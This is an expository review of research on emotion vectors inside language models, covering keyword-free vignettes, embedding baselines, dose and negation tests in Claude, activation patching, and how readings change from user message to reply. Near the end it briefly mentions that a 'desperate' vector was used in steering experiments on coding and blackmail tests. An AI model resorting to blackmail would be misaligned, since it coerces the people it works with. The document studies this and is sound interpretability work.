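Each token's first list of numbers comes from an embedding table, which has one fixed entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for "cold" is the same in "a cold beer" and "a cold stare". Only the layers after the table can use context. Hollowell used the table to test how much of the geometry depends on context. For the same 205,200 stories, Hollowell averaged the table's entries for the tokens from the 50th onward, subtracted the grand mean and cleaned the result, without running any layers.

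Much of the structure found at layer 31 was already present. The first component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99. The similarities between all pairs of emotions matched those at layer 31 with a score of 0.88, about the same as for the model's first twelve layers. Arousal was the exception, at 0.18 compared with 0.67.

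An average of embeddings contains no information about word order. "The doctor is calm but the patient is afraid" has the same average as "The patient is calm but the doctor is afraid". Shuffling the tokens after the 49th in every story would not change the embedding vectors. These vectors cannot represent who is afraid, whether the fear has passed or whether a "not" applies to it. Yet they still place fear near panic and far from joy.

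Hollowell's follow-up found the same pattern in all six Gemma 2 models, with valence correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 from the embedding table and no significant correlation for arousal. As an even simpler baseline, Hollowell also split the 100 topics into two halves and tried to match each emotion in one half with the same emotion in the other, using only the words in the stories and no model. This worked for about 88% of the 171 emotions, and removing the emotion names from the vocabulary made no difference. The stories about each emotion evidently have a characteristic vocabulary even when they never name it.

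None of this shows that the vectors at layer 31 follow only words. The later layers improve the match with human valence ratings and account for nearly all of the match with arousal ratings, and Hollowell did not test whether the valence direction at layer 31 is the same as the one in the embedding table. But an analysis that averages over 1,200 stories cannot distinguish a vector that follows the operative emotion from one that follows the vocabulary around it, because the two occur together in those stories. The geometry also gives little information about individual tokens. In ordinary documents, more than half of Hollowell's vectors have their highest reading at a numeral, punctuation mark, space or function word such as "the".

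## Do the features respond to meaning or to emotion words?

Researchers have separated emotions from emotion words by using text that conveys an emotion without naming it, negating emotion words with "not", and changing one digit so that a harmless message describes an emergency.

### Prompts, doses and negation in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In the "afraid" message, someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. In the "calm" message, the user is watching the rain with a cup of tea and wants a book to read. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Claude's activity at the colon after "Assistant" and each of the twelve emotion vectors. The intended emotion generally stood out. Good news raised similarity to the "happy" and "proud" vectors, and loss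 or threat raised similarity to the "sad" and "afraid" vectors.

A vector that responded only to its own name could not do this. But several of the messages contain other emotional wording. The user who forgot a birthday feels "terrible", the one whose coworker took credit wants "to scream", and the one with the long marriage feels "grateful", one of the 171 emotion words. The messages also differ in topic, so no two differ only in emotion. And readings at the colon after "Assistant" may partly reflect the coming reply. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, even the one about the break-in, probably because Claude was about to be sympathetic.

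Hollowell's failed replication of this test, described earlier, is only weak evidence against the Claude result, because Hollowell took readings at the end of the user's message instead of at the Assistant colon.

The Tylenol test controls the wording much more tightly. It varies only the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from safe to dangerous, and the readings at the Assistant colon changed with the dose. In a second version, the user feels "really great" after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, reports that the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. For an adult, 1,000 mg is an ordinary dose, while 8,000 mg is about twice the usual daily limit.

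Sofroniew and colleagues compared the "terrified" readings for the two doses at every layer. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit "1" or "8". In later layers the reading was higher for 8,000 mg, and the gap was largest at the colon after "Assistant".

Surface cues cannot easily explain this. Both messages use the same cheerful wording, and neither contains a frightening word. If the digit 8 were associated with fear in the training text, the early layers should show a difference at the digit, and they don't. The model has to combine the number with the unit and the drug to produce the higher reading. The "terrified" reading also rose during the user's message, even though the user is delighted. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the reading reflects the model's assessment of the situation, not the feeling the user expresses.

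The negation test compared users who say they are feeling an emotion with users who say they are not feeling it. At the emotion word, the early layers gave similar positive readings in both cases. By the late layers, the reading had dropped to nearly zero for the negated version but stayed strongly positive for the other. At the colon after "Assistant", the difference also appeared only in later layers.

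Only the early layers, therefore, behave roughly as the surface-cue account predicts. Negation has largely taken effect by the layer that most of the other Claude results come from. The late reading falls to zero, whereas sentiment readings in GPT-2 became strongly negative. This makes sense because someone who is not angry could be calm, bored or sad, so "not angry" should remove anger without adding any other particular emotion.

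The Tylenol and negation results depend on readings at individual tokens, and Hollowell did not reproduce them in Gemma. Hollowell's saved data don't include the length of the activity vector at each token, which is needed to compute cosine similarity.

### Keyword-free stories in six open models

Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* uses many more texts but tests smaller models. Keeman wrote 96 short vignettes that convey emotion through situation and behaviour alone. One describes a woman's kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold, and a man's photo and a small urn across from her seat. The vignettes cover eight emotions from a scheme by the psychologist Robert Plutchik: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. Each emotion has four vignettes on each of three topics, which for grief are a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship.

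Keeman also wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics. For comparison, the study includes 80 texts rich in emotion keywords, ten for each emotion, from a crowdsourced collection in which people write things like "I was devastated".

The six models were base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In each prompt, Keeman gave the model two worked examples that contained emotion words, then asked it to classify the emotion in a text. Keeman recorded the model's activity at the colon after "Answer". The worked examples do not seem to explain the results, because the one model that Keeman tested without them scored just as well.

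Keeman then trained logistic-regression probes on this activity and measured their AUROC on held-out texts. For a yes-or-no question, AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.0.

The probes scored 0.999 or 1.000 in every model when distinguishing emotional from neutral keyword-free texts, and reached this level between 9% and 38% of the way through the layers. The table shows the scores for the harder task of identifying which of the eight emotions a text conveys. For the last two columns, Keeman trained the probe on one kind of text and tested it on the other.

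| Model | Keyword-rich | Keyword-free | Trained on keyword-rich, tested on keyword-free | Trained on keyword-free, tested on keyword-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-trained | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
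| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Removing the emotion keywords lowered the score by 4.6% to 6.6% in the smallest models and by 1.1% to 1.9% in the larger ones. The base version lost less than the instruction-trained version in every pair, so models evidently learn to detect emotion without these keywords during pretraining.

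Keeman concludes that models contain two separable mechanisms. "Affect reception" detects emotional content without needing keywords, while "emotion categorization" identifies the specific emotion and partly depends on keywords. The scores alone are weak evidence for this division. Choosing among eight emotions is harder than choosing between emotional and neutral, so a single mechanism could also score lower on the eight-way task. Scores on the emotional-or-neutral task are also so close to perfect that they couldn't show a small benefit from keywords.

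AUROC is also a lenient measure for eight emotions. A score of 0.933 means, roughly, that the grief probe scores a grief text above a text about another emotion 93% of the time. Picking the right emotion out of eight is harder. Keeman gives the chance level as 12.5%, which is the chance of guessing the right emotion out of eight, but the chance level for AUROC is 0.5.

The transfer results test the surface-cue account more directly. A probe that had learned only emotion words would fail on texts without them, but the probes trained on keyword-rich texts scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the keyword-free texts. The two sets also have little style in common, since many people wrote one and a single psychologist wrote the other. Transfer worked better in the opposite direction, which Keeman attributes to a purer emotional signal in the keyword-free texts. A simpler explanation is that the keyword-rich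 texts are easier to classify, as the first column shows, so any reasonable probe would do well on them.

Keeman also disabled layers one at a time to see which ones accuracy depended on. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 1B, disabling attention in a single layer reduced accuracy by 52.5% on keyword-rich texts and by 91.7% on keyword-free ones. In both versions of Gemma 2 9B, disabling attention in any single layer reduced accuracy by no more than 20% on either kind of text. Small models apparently rely more on emotion words than larger models do.

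However, Keeman trained most of these probes on the same kind of vignette used to test them. Their success shows that the models' activity contains information about unnamed emotions, but the emotion vectors in the Claude study, which were computed from Claude's stories, might still fail to detect it.

### What the patching result means

Keeman tested whether the models use the information that the probes find by using activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. For example, the model reads a text about rage, and the researcher saves its activity at the answer colon in one layer. The model then reads a text about grief, and the researcher replaces its activity at the answer colon in the same layer with the saved activity. The researcher then lets the remaining layers run and records which emotion the model names.

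When both texts were keyword-rich, patches succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases at the best layers, compared with 44.6% to 62.5% when both were keyword-free. Keeman then patched activity from keyword-rich texts into runs on keyword-free ones. These patches succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases when the two texts had the same emotion and in every case when the emotions differed, but these results come from only 8 and 17 pairs, respectively.

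Surprisingly, a rage patch works better on a grief text than a grief patch does. Keeman explains this by saying that the patch transfers only a signal that something emotionally important is happening, not rage itself, and that the model then correctly answers "grief" from the text. If so, detecting emotion and identifying it are separate steps.

This explanation conflicts with the study's definition of success, which is that the model's answer shifts towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, the rage patch succeeds if the answer moves towards "rage", but the explanation requires the answer to be "grief". A perfect success rate under the study's definition would show that the patches do transfer a specific emotion. The paper does not list the emotions the models named, so readers cannot tell which description is right.

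A patch could also work simply by replacing one answer with another. In Llama 3 8B, the most successful patches were at layer 26 of 32, where the model may have already largely determined its answer. Replacing all the activity at the answer colon could then change the answer to "rage" whether or not the model represents rage in the same way with and without keywords.

The patching experiment is therefore poor evidence for two mechanisms. The transfer scores, which do not have this problem, are better evidence that models represent named and unnamed emotions similarly.

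### How well the vignettes control for cues

Keeman wrote all the vignettes, and no independent readers checked which emotions they convey. In an earlier set of vignettes that Keeman cites, people identified the intended emotion more than 80% of the time. Because Keeman's vignettes have a single author, a probe might learn that author's writing habits, such as describing grief through objects and rage through documents. The transfer test reduces this concern, because those habits would help little on texts by other people.

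The vignettes contain almost none of the emotion words on Keeman's lists, but they still contain cues such as the urn. Hollowell's word-only baseline suggests that such cues can be enough to identify most emotions. A similar baseline trained on Keeman's vignettes would show how much of the probes' success depends on understanding context. Keeman instead used fixed lists of about 20 to 25 words per emotion, which miss cues like "urn".

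Training and testing the probe on different topics would also help. If a probe trained on the career and relationship vignettes then recognised grief after a death, it could not be relying on words specific to funerals. Keeman balanced the emotions across training and test sets but does not report holding out a whole topic.

The perfect score after only three or four layers is another reason for caution. Keeman interprets it as rapid detection of emotional significance, but it might also occur if the emotional and neutral texts use different words, since early layers have had little chance to combine those words into a representation of a situation.

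One control partly addresses this. Keeman wrote 24 vivid but unemotional texts, on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, that were similar to the vignettes in length and sensory detail. He then ran the emotional-or-neutral probe for the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 1B on them. At layer 10, the probe gave these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. The highest score was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat. So the probe at layer 10 was not just detecting vivid writing.

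At the earliest layer, however, the vivid texts averaged 0.32, and some scored above 0.5. The average did not fall below 0.17 until layer 7, but the same model had already reached its perfect AUROC by layer 4. That early AUROC therefore cannot establish that the model understands the situation by layer 4. The layer-10 result is more convincing, though it covers only one small model.

Keeman also examined whether texts about the same emotion group together in the models' activity. In four of the six models, texts grouped more by whether they were keyword-rich or keyword-free than by emotion. This is only weak evidence that the models respond to surface cues, because both kinds of grouping were weak and the two sets of texts also differ in authorship and style.

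A more specific test compared grief vignettes on different topics with each other and with vignettes about other emotions, and did the same for the remaining seven emotions. None of the 48 tests, eight for each of six models, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most differences in similarity were between 0.001 and 0.005, but the sample could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.009, so the null result is almost no evidence for or against an effect.

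### AIPsy-Affect

Keeman built AIPsy-Affect, a set of 480 texts, to allow stronger tests. It contains 192 intense keyword-free vignettes, 192 matched neutral texts, 48 vignettes of moderate intensity, and 48 vivid texts with no emotional content. The vignettes cover the same eight emotions, but across six topics instead of three.

The matched pairs are its most useful feature. In one rage vignette, a father has thrown papers across the floor because his daughter's college fund is empty and his brother's signature is on the withdrawals. In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers on a table, the fund has grown, and his brother helped open the account. The characters, setting and most of the objects stay the same, and the texts are 82 and 81 words long. Any difference in readings between the two cannot come from the topic of family finances or from the word "furious".

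Keeman used existing language tools to check for emotional wording that might remain in the vignettes. The emotional vignettes scored differently from the neutral ones on a sentiment word list, but none of the strongly positive or negative words named an emotion. They included situational words such as "death", "died" and "wrong". So the matched pairs exclude emotion words but still contain some cues that usually accompany emotional events.

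Keeman also tried a small neural classifier trained on Reddit comments. It gave the emotional vignettes a higher average probability of being emotional than their neutral versions (0.439 compared with 0.236). But it identified the right emotion for only 5.2% of the emotional vignettes, compared with 82.5% of keyword-rich texts, and labeled most of the vignettes "disgust". Random guessing among its seven categories would be right 14.3% of the time, so the classifier's errors were systematic.

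This result can't be fairly compared with the probe scores of 0.93 to 0.99 in Keeman's earlier study, although it looks much worse. The figures measure different things, and the probes, unlike the classifier, had been trained on similar vignettes. The classifier result still shows that word lists and ordinary emotion detectors would struggle with these texts, so the texts are a useful test for the emotion vectors.

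The new set only partly fixes the problem of statistical power. It has 24 intense vignettes for each emotion, up from 12, but still only four for each emotion in each topic. Keeman's earlier paper estimated that the geometry tests needed about three times that many, or 12 per topic. Like the earlier texts, the new ones had one author and no independent readers, and they are all in English and in the third person.

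*AIPsy-Affect* introduces the texts but does not measure any emotion vectors on them. A useful next step would be to apply vectors computed from Claude's stories to the matched pairs, without retraining them. If the "furious" reading rises when the brother stole the money but not when he helped save it, the vector has generalised beyond emotion words and the stories that produced it.

### Why a passage can be more reliable than a token

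All these texts are short pieces written or selected for an experiment. To see how the vectors behave on more ordinary text, Hollowell ran Gemma 2 27B on 47,274 documents (about 25.1 million tokens), including articles and chatbot conversations. For each vector, Hollowell found the token with the highest reading.

For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token was one with no conceptual content, such as a numeral or function word. Hollowell did not check whether the other 81 peaks were related to their emotions, so 52.6% is the minimum share of unrelated peaks.

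Numerals were the most common of these, and 36 vectors had their highest reading on one. The numerals came from a collection of chats that replaces people's names with labels such as "NAME_1". In a phrase like "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the highest reading could fall on the "1". Eight of ten joy-related vectors had their highest reading on the same numeral in the same document.

The highest readings also tended not to fall on emotion words. Hollowell took the 20 documents with the strongest readings for each vector, 3,420 cases in total. The document contained the vector's emotion word in 148 of these cases, and the highest reading fell on that word in 9 of them (6.1%).

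The low count of 148 also matters because it means that in about 96% of cases, the document produced one of the strongest readings for an emotion without containing its name. A vector that responded only to the name could not do that. The 6.1% figure is less informative, because a vector can respond to a word and still have its highest reading elsewhere. A model can store information about an earlier word at a later comma or name, as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment.

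Some tokens may also produce high readings for reasons unrelated to emotion. Hollowell tested this with 200 random directions, and their peaks fell on non-conceptual tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. So the problem is not specific to emotion vectors, whose peaks fall on meaningful words somewhat more often than those of random directions.

A passage can still give a reliable reading. In an invented example, the "sad" vector gives the following readings at four tokens in each of two sentences. The numeral adds a lot to the reading in both sentences, and the funeral adds 3 at every token.

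| Sentence | Place | "NAME_" | "1" | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the funeral, NAME_1 wept | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| At the station, NAME_1 slept | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The average reading is higher for the funeral sentence, and so is the reading at every matching token. But the highest reading in both sentences is at "1", so someone who looked only at the peaks might conclude that the vector detects numerals. Searching millions of tokens for the highest reading makes this problem worse, because the search tends to pick out tokens that combine a real signal with the largest accidental boost. An average over a passage is less sensitive to one strange token.

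Hollowell found that most top passages were emotionally appropriate when read as a whole, even where the highest token was not. But most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both. Hollowell does not give an overall percentage of appropriate passages, so it is hard to tell how reliable the vectors are on ordinary documents.

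Each vector also gave a higher average reading on the stories for its own emotion than on ordinary text. The difference was at least 1.01 standard deviations, with a median of 2.08 across the vectors. Hollowell does not treat this as independent confirmation, since the vectors came from those same stories, but it does show that the readings on the stories stand out from ordinary variation. The difference was smallest for general forms of distress, such as "troubled" and "upset", and largest for emotions with a more distinctive style of writing, such as "playful".

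Distinguishing similar emotions is harder. Hollowell took the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors. The 320 results contained only 72 different peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell describes the group as acting like one detector for a racing heart. A strong "scared" reading on ordinary text is therefore better evidence of fear in general than of being scared specifically.

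Finally, Hollowell checked whether vectors that point in similar directions also give similar readings. For every pair of vectors, Hollowell calculated how closely their readings rose and fell together across 831,703 tokens, then compared this correlation with the pair's cosine similarity. The two measures matched closely across pairs, with a correlation of 0.907. Excluding tokens with extreme readings reduced it only to 0.894, so the match does not depend on those tokens.

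Some of this match follows mathematically from how readings are calculated. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will give nearly the same reading for almost any activity, whether or not they represent emotions. If the activity varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' readings would be exactly their cosine similarity. Real activity varies more in some directions than others, so a value of 0.907 was not guaranteed. But Hollowell did not run the same comparison with non-emotional directions, and the tokens came only from documents with especially high readings. The result shows that the geometry carries over to other text, but it is weaker evidence that this is the geometry of emotion.

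### Emotion or situation

These results contradict the version of the surface-cue account in which the features respond only to emotion words. Named and unnamed emotions produce similar enough activity that probes transfer between them. In Gemma, most of the documents with the strongest readings do not contain the emotion word. In Claude's later layers, putting "not" before an emotion word largely removes the reading.

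A broader version, in which the vectors respond to words for emotional events, is harder to rule out because Keeman's vignettes and Hollowell's documents both contain many such words. The Tylenol test is the best evidence against it, because the same words produce different readings when one digit changes the meaning. But the test covers a narrow range of examples in one model.

A model could understand a text perfectly and still represent something other than the emotion. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may follow features of a situation, such as how few options someone has or whether the consequences can be undone. People often describe desperate situations in the language of desperation, so a vector computed from stories about desperate characters would capture both the situation and the language. Peiris considers this a problem for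 any method that starts with human emotion labels, whatever stories it uses.

The Tylenol result fits this alternative well. The "terrified" reading rises even though the user feels great, so the vector could be following danger. On the operative-emotion account, it could instead be following concern relevant to Claude's reply. Keeman's matched pairs do not separate these possibilities either, because the emotional version of each story changes both what happens and how someone would feel about it. The readings also respond to negation, which changes the stated feeling without changing an event. This is some evidence that they do not follow situations alone, although the test relies on emotion words.

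A better test would keep the event fixed and vary the emotion only through behaviour. For example, two people might be at the open door of a plane, about to make the same parachute jump. One hums as she checks her straps, and the other cannot let go of the door frame. The "afraid" reading tracks the danger if it is equally high for both, and the second person's fear if it is high only for her.

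## How readings change from the user's message to the reply

When a frightened user writes to a reassuring assistant, a short text contains two emotions. The readings of emotion vectors should change between the user's message and the Assistant's reply if the vectors follow the emotion that matters at each point, and stay much the same if they follow the user's emotion throughout.

The twelve messages that each evoke an emotion without naming it cannot show whether the reading at the colon after "Assistant" reflects the user's emotion or the reply's. A parent whose daughter has just taken her first steps is happy, and a fitting reply is happy too, so a high "happy" reading there could reflect either.

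### Eight mismatched messages

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore used eight user messages, most of which call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. One user finds AI systems unnerving, another complains that Claude's last answer was a waste of time, and a third has put their whole retirement fund into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's advice. Two users are calm when they should be worried: one has had sharp chest pains for weeks, and the other plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours awake. Of the remaining three, one has lost a job without warning, one has another dull sales report to write, and one has just learned that honey never spoils. Every message ends with "What do you think?"

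Across the messages, the correlation between the readings at the full stop before this question and those at the Assistant colon was only 0.11, so the first gave almost no indication of the second. The "loving" reading rose substantially between these two points in all eight cases, even when the user had just criticised Claude. Some emotions did carry over. The readings appeared to depend on whether an emotion suited both the message and the reply, as excitement about the honey does, or only the reply, as calm does when the user is afraid of Claude or annoyed with it.

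The words between the two measuring points are the same in all eight conversations, so they add no information about the user's feelings. The difference between the readings must come from how the model processes the message as its turn to reply approaches.

However, a full stop and a colon are different tokens, and a token can raise a reading for reasons unrelated to emotion, as Hollowell found with numerals. If the colon raised "loving" in every conversation, the reading would rise in all eight cases whatever the user said. Another Claude transcript suggests that the vector does not simply respond to the Assistant's turn. After a user sent a message full of misused technical terms, the "loving" reading was negative through most of Claude's businesslike reasoning about it and became positive only towards the end, where Claude considered how to be patient and helpful. But to know how much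 of the rise at the colon is due to the user's situation, researchers would need to compare it with the rise after an unemotional request, such as a unit conversion.

### From the colon into the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of a reply to each message and averaged the readings over those tokens. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the readings at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the user's full stop. They conclude that the "prepared" emotional content at the colon carries over into the reply.

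The figure of 0.59 is still fairly high. A reply usually has something in common with the message it answers, and the reply about honey expresses the same amazement as the user's message. The low correlation of 0.11 might make the two speakers seem more separate than they are.

The three correlations are also hard to reconcile. If they all came from the same set of readings, the two reply correlations would put a lower limit on the correlation between the full stop and the colon:

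0.87 × 0.59 − √((1 − 0.87²) × (1 − 0.59²)) ≈ 0.12

The reported 0.11 is possible only because of rounding, and it would mean that the reply readings were almost exactly a weighted sum of the other two sets. More likely, the two analyses selected different vectors or scaled the readings differently. This does not affect the comparison between 0.87 and 0.59, but combining either figure with 0.11 requires caution.

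Readings at the colon and in the reply could correlate strongly even if Claude were not preparing a particular reply at the colon. If Claude were equally warm in every conversation and never angry, the "loving" reading would be high in both places and the "angry" reading would be low in both. The correlation across emotions would then be strong even though neither reading varied with the user's message. Claude does have a typical profile of this kind. Over a larger set of prompts, many of them emotionally challenging, the average cosine similarity at the colon ranged from 0.050 for "empathetic" to −0.044 for "impatient". Subtracting each vector's average over the prompts would remove this effect, but with eight prompts it would leave only eight points for each emotion.

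Sofroniew and colleagues ran the same larger set of prompts on both the base model and the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, the user tells Claude that it is the wisest AI they have ever met and "basically perfect". The base model's reply begins by saying that it is flattered, while the finished model says that such praise makes it "a bit uncomfortable". At the colon, the finished model had lower readings than the base model for "happy", "excited" and "jubilant" and higher ones for "vulnerable", "uneasy" and "troubled". Both models received the same message, so the user's emotion cannot explain the difference. Across prompts, the two models' readings differed most in the later layers, where the planned reply should have the most influence.

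However, most of this change was shared across messages. The average shift on challenging prompts correlated at 0.90 with the shift on neutral ones. The colon therefore appears to represent both how the Assistant generally speaks and the tone of the next reply, and the correlation of 0.87 probably reflects both.

Models may represent some features of a reply before writing it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict features of a reply from the activity of eight open models at the end of the prompt. They chose features that the first token could not reveal, such as the length of the answer, the number of steps in a solution, and which animal would appear in a story. The predictions were well above chance and still worked on prompts from different datasets. Accuracy was highest near the start of the reply, fell in the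 middle and recovered towards the end. Some of these features may be predictable from the request alone, since a question that asks for a detailed explanation usually gets a long answer. The study did not test emotion, but it makes preparation at the colon more plausible.

Accuracy drops midway, which is a reason not to generalise from 20 tokens. One of Claude's replies to the eight messages stops at "A few thoughts:", and the one about honey breaks off at the start of a new sentence. Replies tend to open with a sentence of sympathy and then give practical advice, so the reading at the colon after "Assistant" might predict the opening well and the rest poorly. Both results also come from one model. Hollowell's replication could not include these tests because base Gemma has no Assistant turn, and none of the eight recent papers Hollowell reviews repeats the full Claude procedure.

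### The anniversary party

Readers can follow the change word by word in another message from the Claude study. The user has been married for ten years and says things have been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other. The user then says, in the same words in both versions, that the couple are throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow with close friends and live music, and asks what to do.

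Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted one version's "happy" reading from the other's at every token and layer. The two versions differ by only one word, so all the other comparisons are between identical tokens.

At the word "hard" or "good", the difference between the two versions was largest in the early layers, which respond mainly to a word's usual associations. This difference almost disappeared when the text moved on to the party, because "party" and "friends" have the same associations in both versions.

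The readings still differed in the later layers at these identical words. The difference was largest at "throwing" and then continued at a low level through the description of the party. "Throwing" is the first word that indicates a party, and whether the party seems joyful or strained depends on the state of the marriage. Attention can copy that information from the earlier sentence.

At the Assistant colon, the late-layer difference became very large again, with a much higher "happy" reading in the version with the good marriage. Although the colon describes neither the marriage nor the party, the model has to begin its answer there, so this is where the state of the marriage has the most influence on the next words. A happy couple needs party ideas, but a struggling couple may need a more careful response about whether to go ahead.

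Sofroniew and colleagues call the early-middle layers "sensory" and the middle-late layers "action" layers, by analogy with perceiving and then responding. The early layers represent the emotion a word usually suggests, the middle layers represent the emotion it conveys in this text, and the later layers represent the emotion that matters for what comes next. Each stage changes gradually into the next. During the user's message, the last two are difficult to separate, because understanding a message also helps to predict how it continues. They separate more clearly at the colon before the reply, where the speaker changes from the user to the assistant.

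The operative-emotion account also predicts a difference in the party sentence, because the marriage is relevant to an anniversary party. The difference therefore does not necessarily show a lasting mood.

A simpler explanation is that attention copies the pleasantness of "good" to later tokens without using it to interpret the party. This example cannot rule that out, because "good" and "hard" are themselves emotional words. The Tylenol test shows the same pattern across layers and is harder to explain this way, because only a digit changes. In the party example, the difference is also larger at some of the shared words than at others, whereas indiscriminate copying would spread it more evenly. However, the party example is only one pair of messages.

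### Three transcripts

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked at longer, more realistic exchanges from tests of Claude's behaviour, including the private reasoning Claude writes before some answers.

In the first transcript, a user is thrilled to be talking to an AI and writes with many exclamation marks. Claude answers warmly but without the user's frantic tone. The "happy" reading is high for both speakers, but "calm" is almost absent from the user's message and appears at the colon before Claude's answer and throughout the answer. "Loving" and "proud" are also active mainly in Claude's turn. If the vectors had followed only the user's mood, "calm" would have stayed low.

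In the second, a user asks Claude to find the payment terms in section 3 of an attached contract, but there is no attachment. The "surprised" reading is minimal during the message and rises sharply in Claude's reasoning, at phrases such as "I don't see" and "There's no file". The user is not surprised, since they believe the contract is there. The file was missing from the start, but the reading rises only when the reasoning turns to its absence. This timing fits the operative-emotion account, because surprise affects how the model continues a sentence about an unexpected absence. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the vector may respond more broadly to violated assumptions, in which case it would represent a kind of situation as much as an emotion. Surface cues may also contribute, since words such as "However" often introduce something unexpected.

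In the third transcript, a user asks in a businesslike tone how to maximise engagement among a group of young, low-income players of a mobile game who spend heavily on features based on chance. In its reasoning, Claude recognises that the request would exploit vulnerable people and lists the harms, and the "angry" reading stays high through much of this reasoning. The reading is somewhat lower during the refusal and much lower when Claude offers other help. The user has expressed no anger, so the reading cannot be following the user's emotion. It may be following Claude's disapproval, the injustice of the plan, or the vocabulary of exploitation, all of which occur together in the reasoning. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the drop at the end may reflect the resolution of an emotional tension. A simpler explanation is that an offer of further help is a standard courtesy, and anger would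 not help to predict its words.

The way these examples were selected limits how far they generalise. For each vector, Sofroniew and colleagues ranked more than 6,000 transcripts by the average reading over the Assistant's tokens, then chose their case studies from the top fifty. Examples from the top 1% can show that a pattern occurs, but not how often, so we can't tell from them how many refusals have a low "angry" reading, or how many missing attachments cause no rise in "surprised".

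The ranking also favours transcripts in which the Assistant's readings are higher than the user's. A transcript near the top for "calm" must have high "calm" readings in the Assistant's turn, but its readings in the user's turn can be high or low. The top transcripts would therefore tend to show this contrast even if the readings varied at random. The changes within Claude's turn are better evidence, because a high average does not determine where the readings peak. The ranking cannot explain why "surprised" rises at the words about the missing file or why "angry" falls by the final question.

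The plots also use a different scale for each transcript, so a dark patch marks a reading that is strong for that conversation, and equally dark patches in two transcripts may represent quite different readings. The vectors used for these examples come from stories. When Sofroniew and colleagues computed separate vectors for each speaker from dialogues, the present-speaker vectors broadly agreed with the story vectors on the twelve earlier messages, but they agreed much less for "calm" and "loving", the two emotions on which much of the contrast between user and reply depends.

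The user's emotion can stay active in the reply alongside a different one. In another transcript, a user says that everything is terrible, and both "sad" and "loving" are strongly active in Claude's answer. "Loving" is strongest where Claude says it is sorry about the rough time, while "sad" increases where Claude describes how hard it is when everything is overwhelming. The user's emotion remains active here because Claude is writing about it. These transcripts are selected examples, but for the "desperate" vector, Sofroniew and colleagues also used steering in coding and blackmail tests.

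### The user's emotion in a smaller model

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, measured how readings changed from message to reply in 200 exchanges with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They took their texts from EmpatheticDialogues, a crowdsourced collection of conversations about emotional situations. For each of ten emotions, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 400 descriptions. They then gave the model 20 opening messages per emotion and had it reply to each in one or two sentences as a medical assistant.

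During the replies, the model's attention heads put 5.8% of their attention on the user's message. Most of the rest went to the instructions, the chat formatting and a marker at the start of the text. Within the message, emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others, and attention to them was strongest in layers 10 to 15 of 28. Probes also identified emotions best at layers within this range. These results are consistent with the model retrieving the user's emotion while it writes.

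Bollepally and colleagues defined an emotion-related token as one whose activity at layer 11 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the vector for the user's emotion. A full stop or an unemotional noun late in the sentence could qualify, because the model has gathered information from the preceding words by that point. Attention heads might attend more to these tokens because they are recent or summarise the message in general, rather than because of the emotion. Comparing these tokens with others at similar positions would help separate the explanations. Bollepally and colleagues also note that attention to a token does not show that the token influences the output.

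They then compared the message and the reply with the vector for the user's emotion. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.239 for the message to 0.125 for the reply, and it fell in 77% of the exchanges. The size of the fall depended on the emotion:

- for "furious" and "angry" it was 0.269 and 0.229;
- for the six emotions related to fear, sadness or loneliness it was between 0.077 and 0.166;
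- for "hopeful" there was almost no change, with a fall of 0.017;
- for "grateful" the similarity rose by 0.070.

The user's emotion was also harder to identify from the replies than from the messages. Its vector ranked first in similarity among the ten for 50.5% of the messages and 36.5% of the replies. For the replies, the figure was 85% when the user's emotion was "grateful", 10% when it was "furious" and zero when it was "devastated".

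### Lost or replaced

The fall may occur because the model loses track of the user's emotion as it writes. Or the model may still represent that emotion when needed, but a different emotion has become relevant to the text it is writing. Suppose a user is furious because someone has scratched their car. The model might reply, "I'm sorry, what a horrible thing to find. Take photographs before you move it," or it might reply, "Cars come in many colours." Both replies would probably have a low similarity to "furious", but only the second would suggest that the model had lost track of the user's anger.

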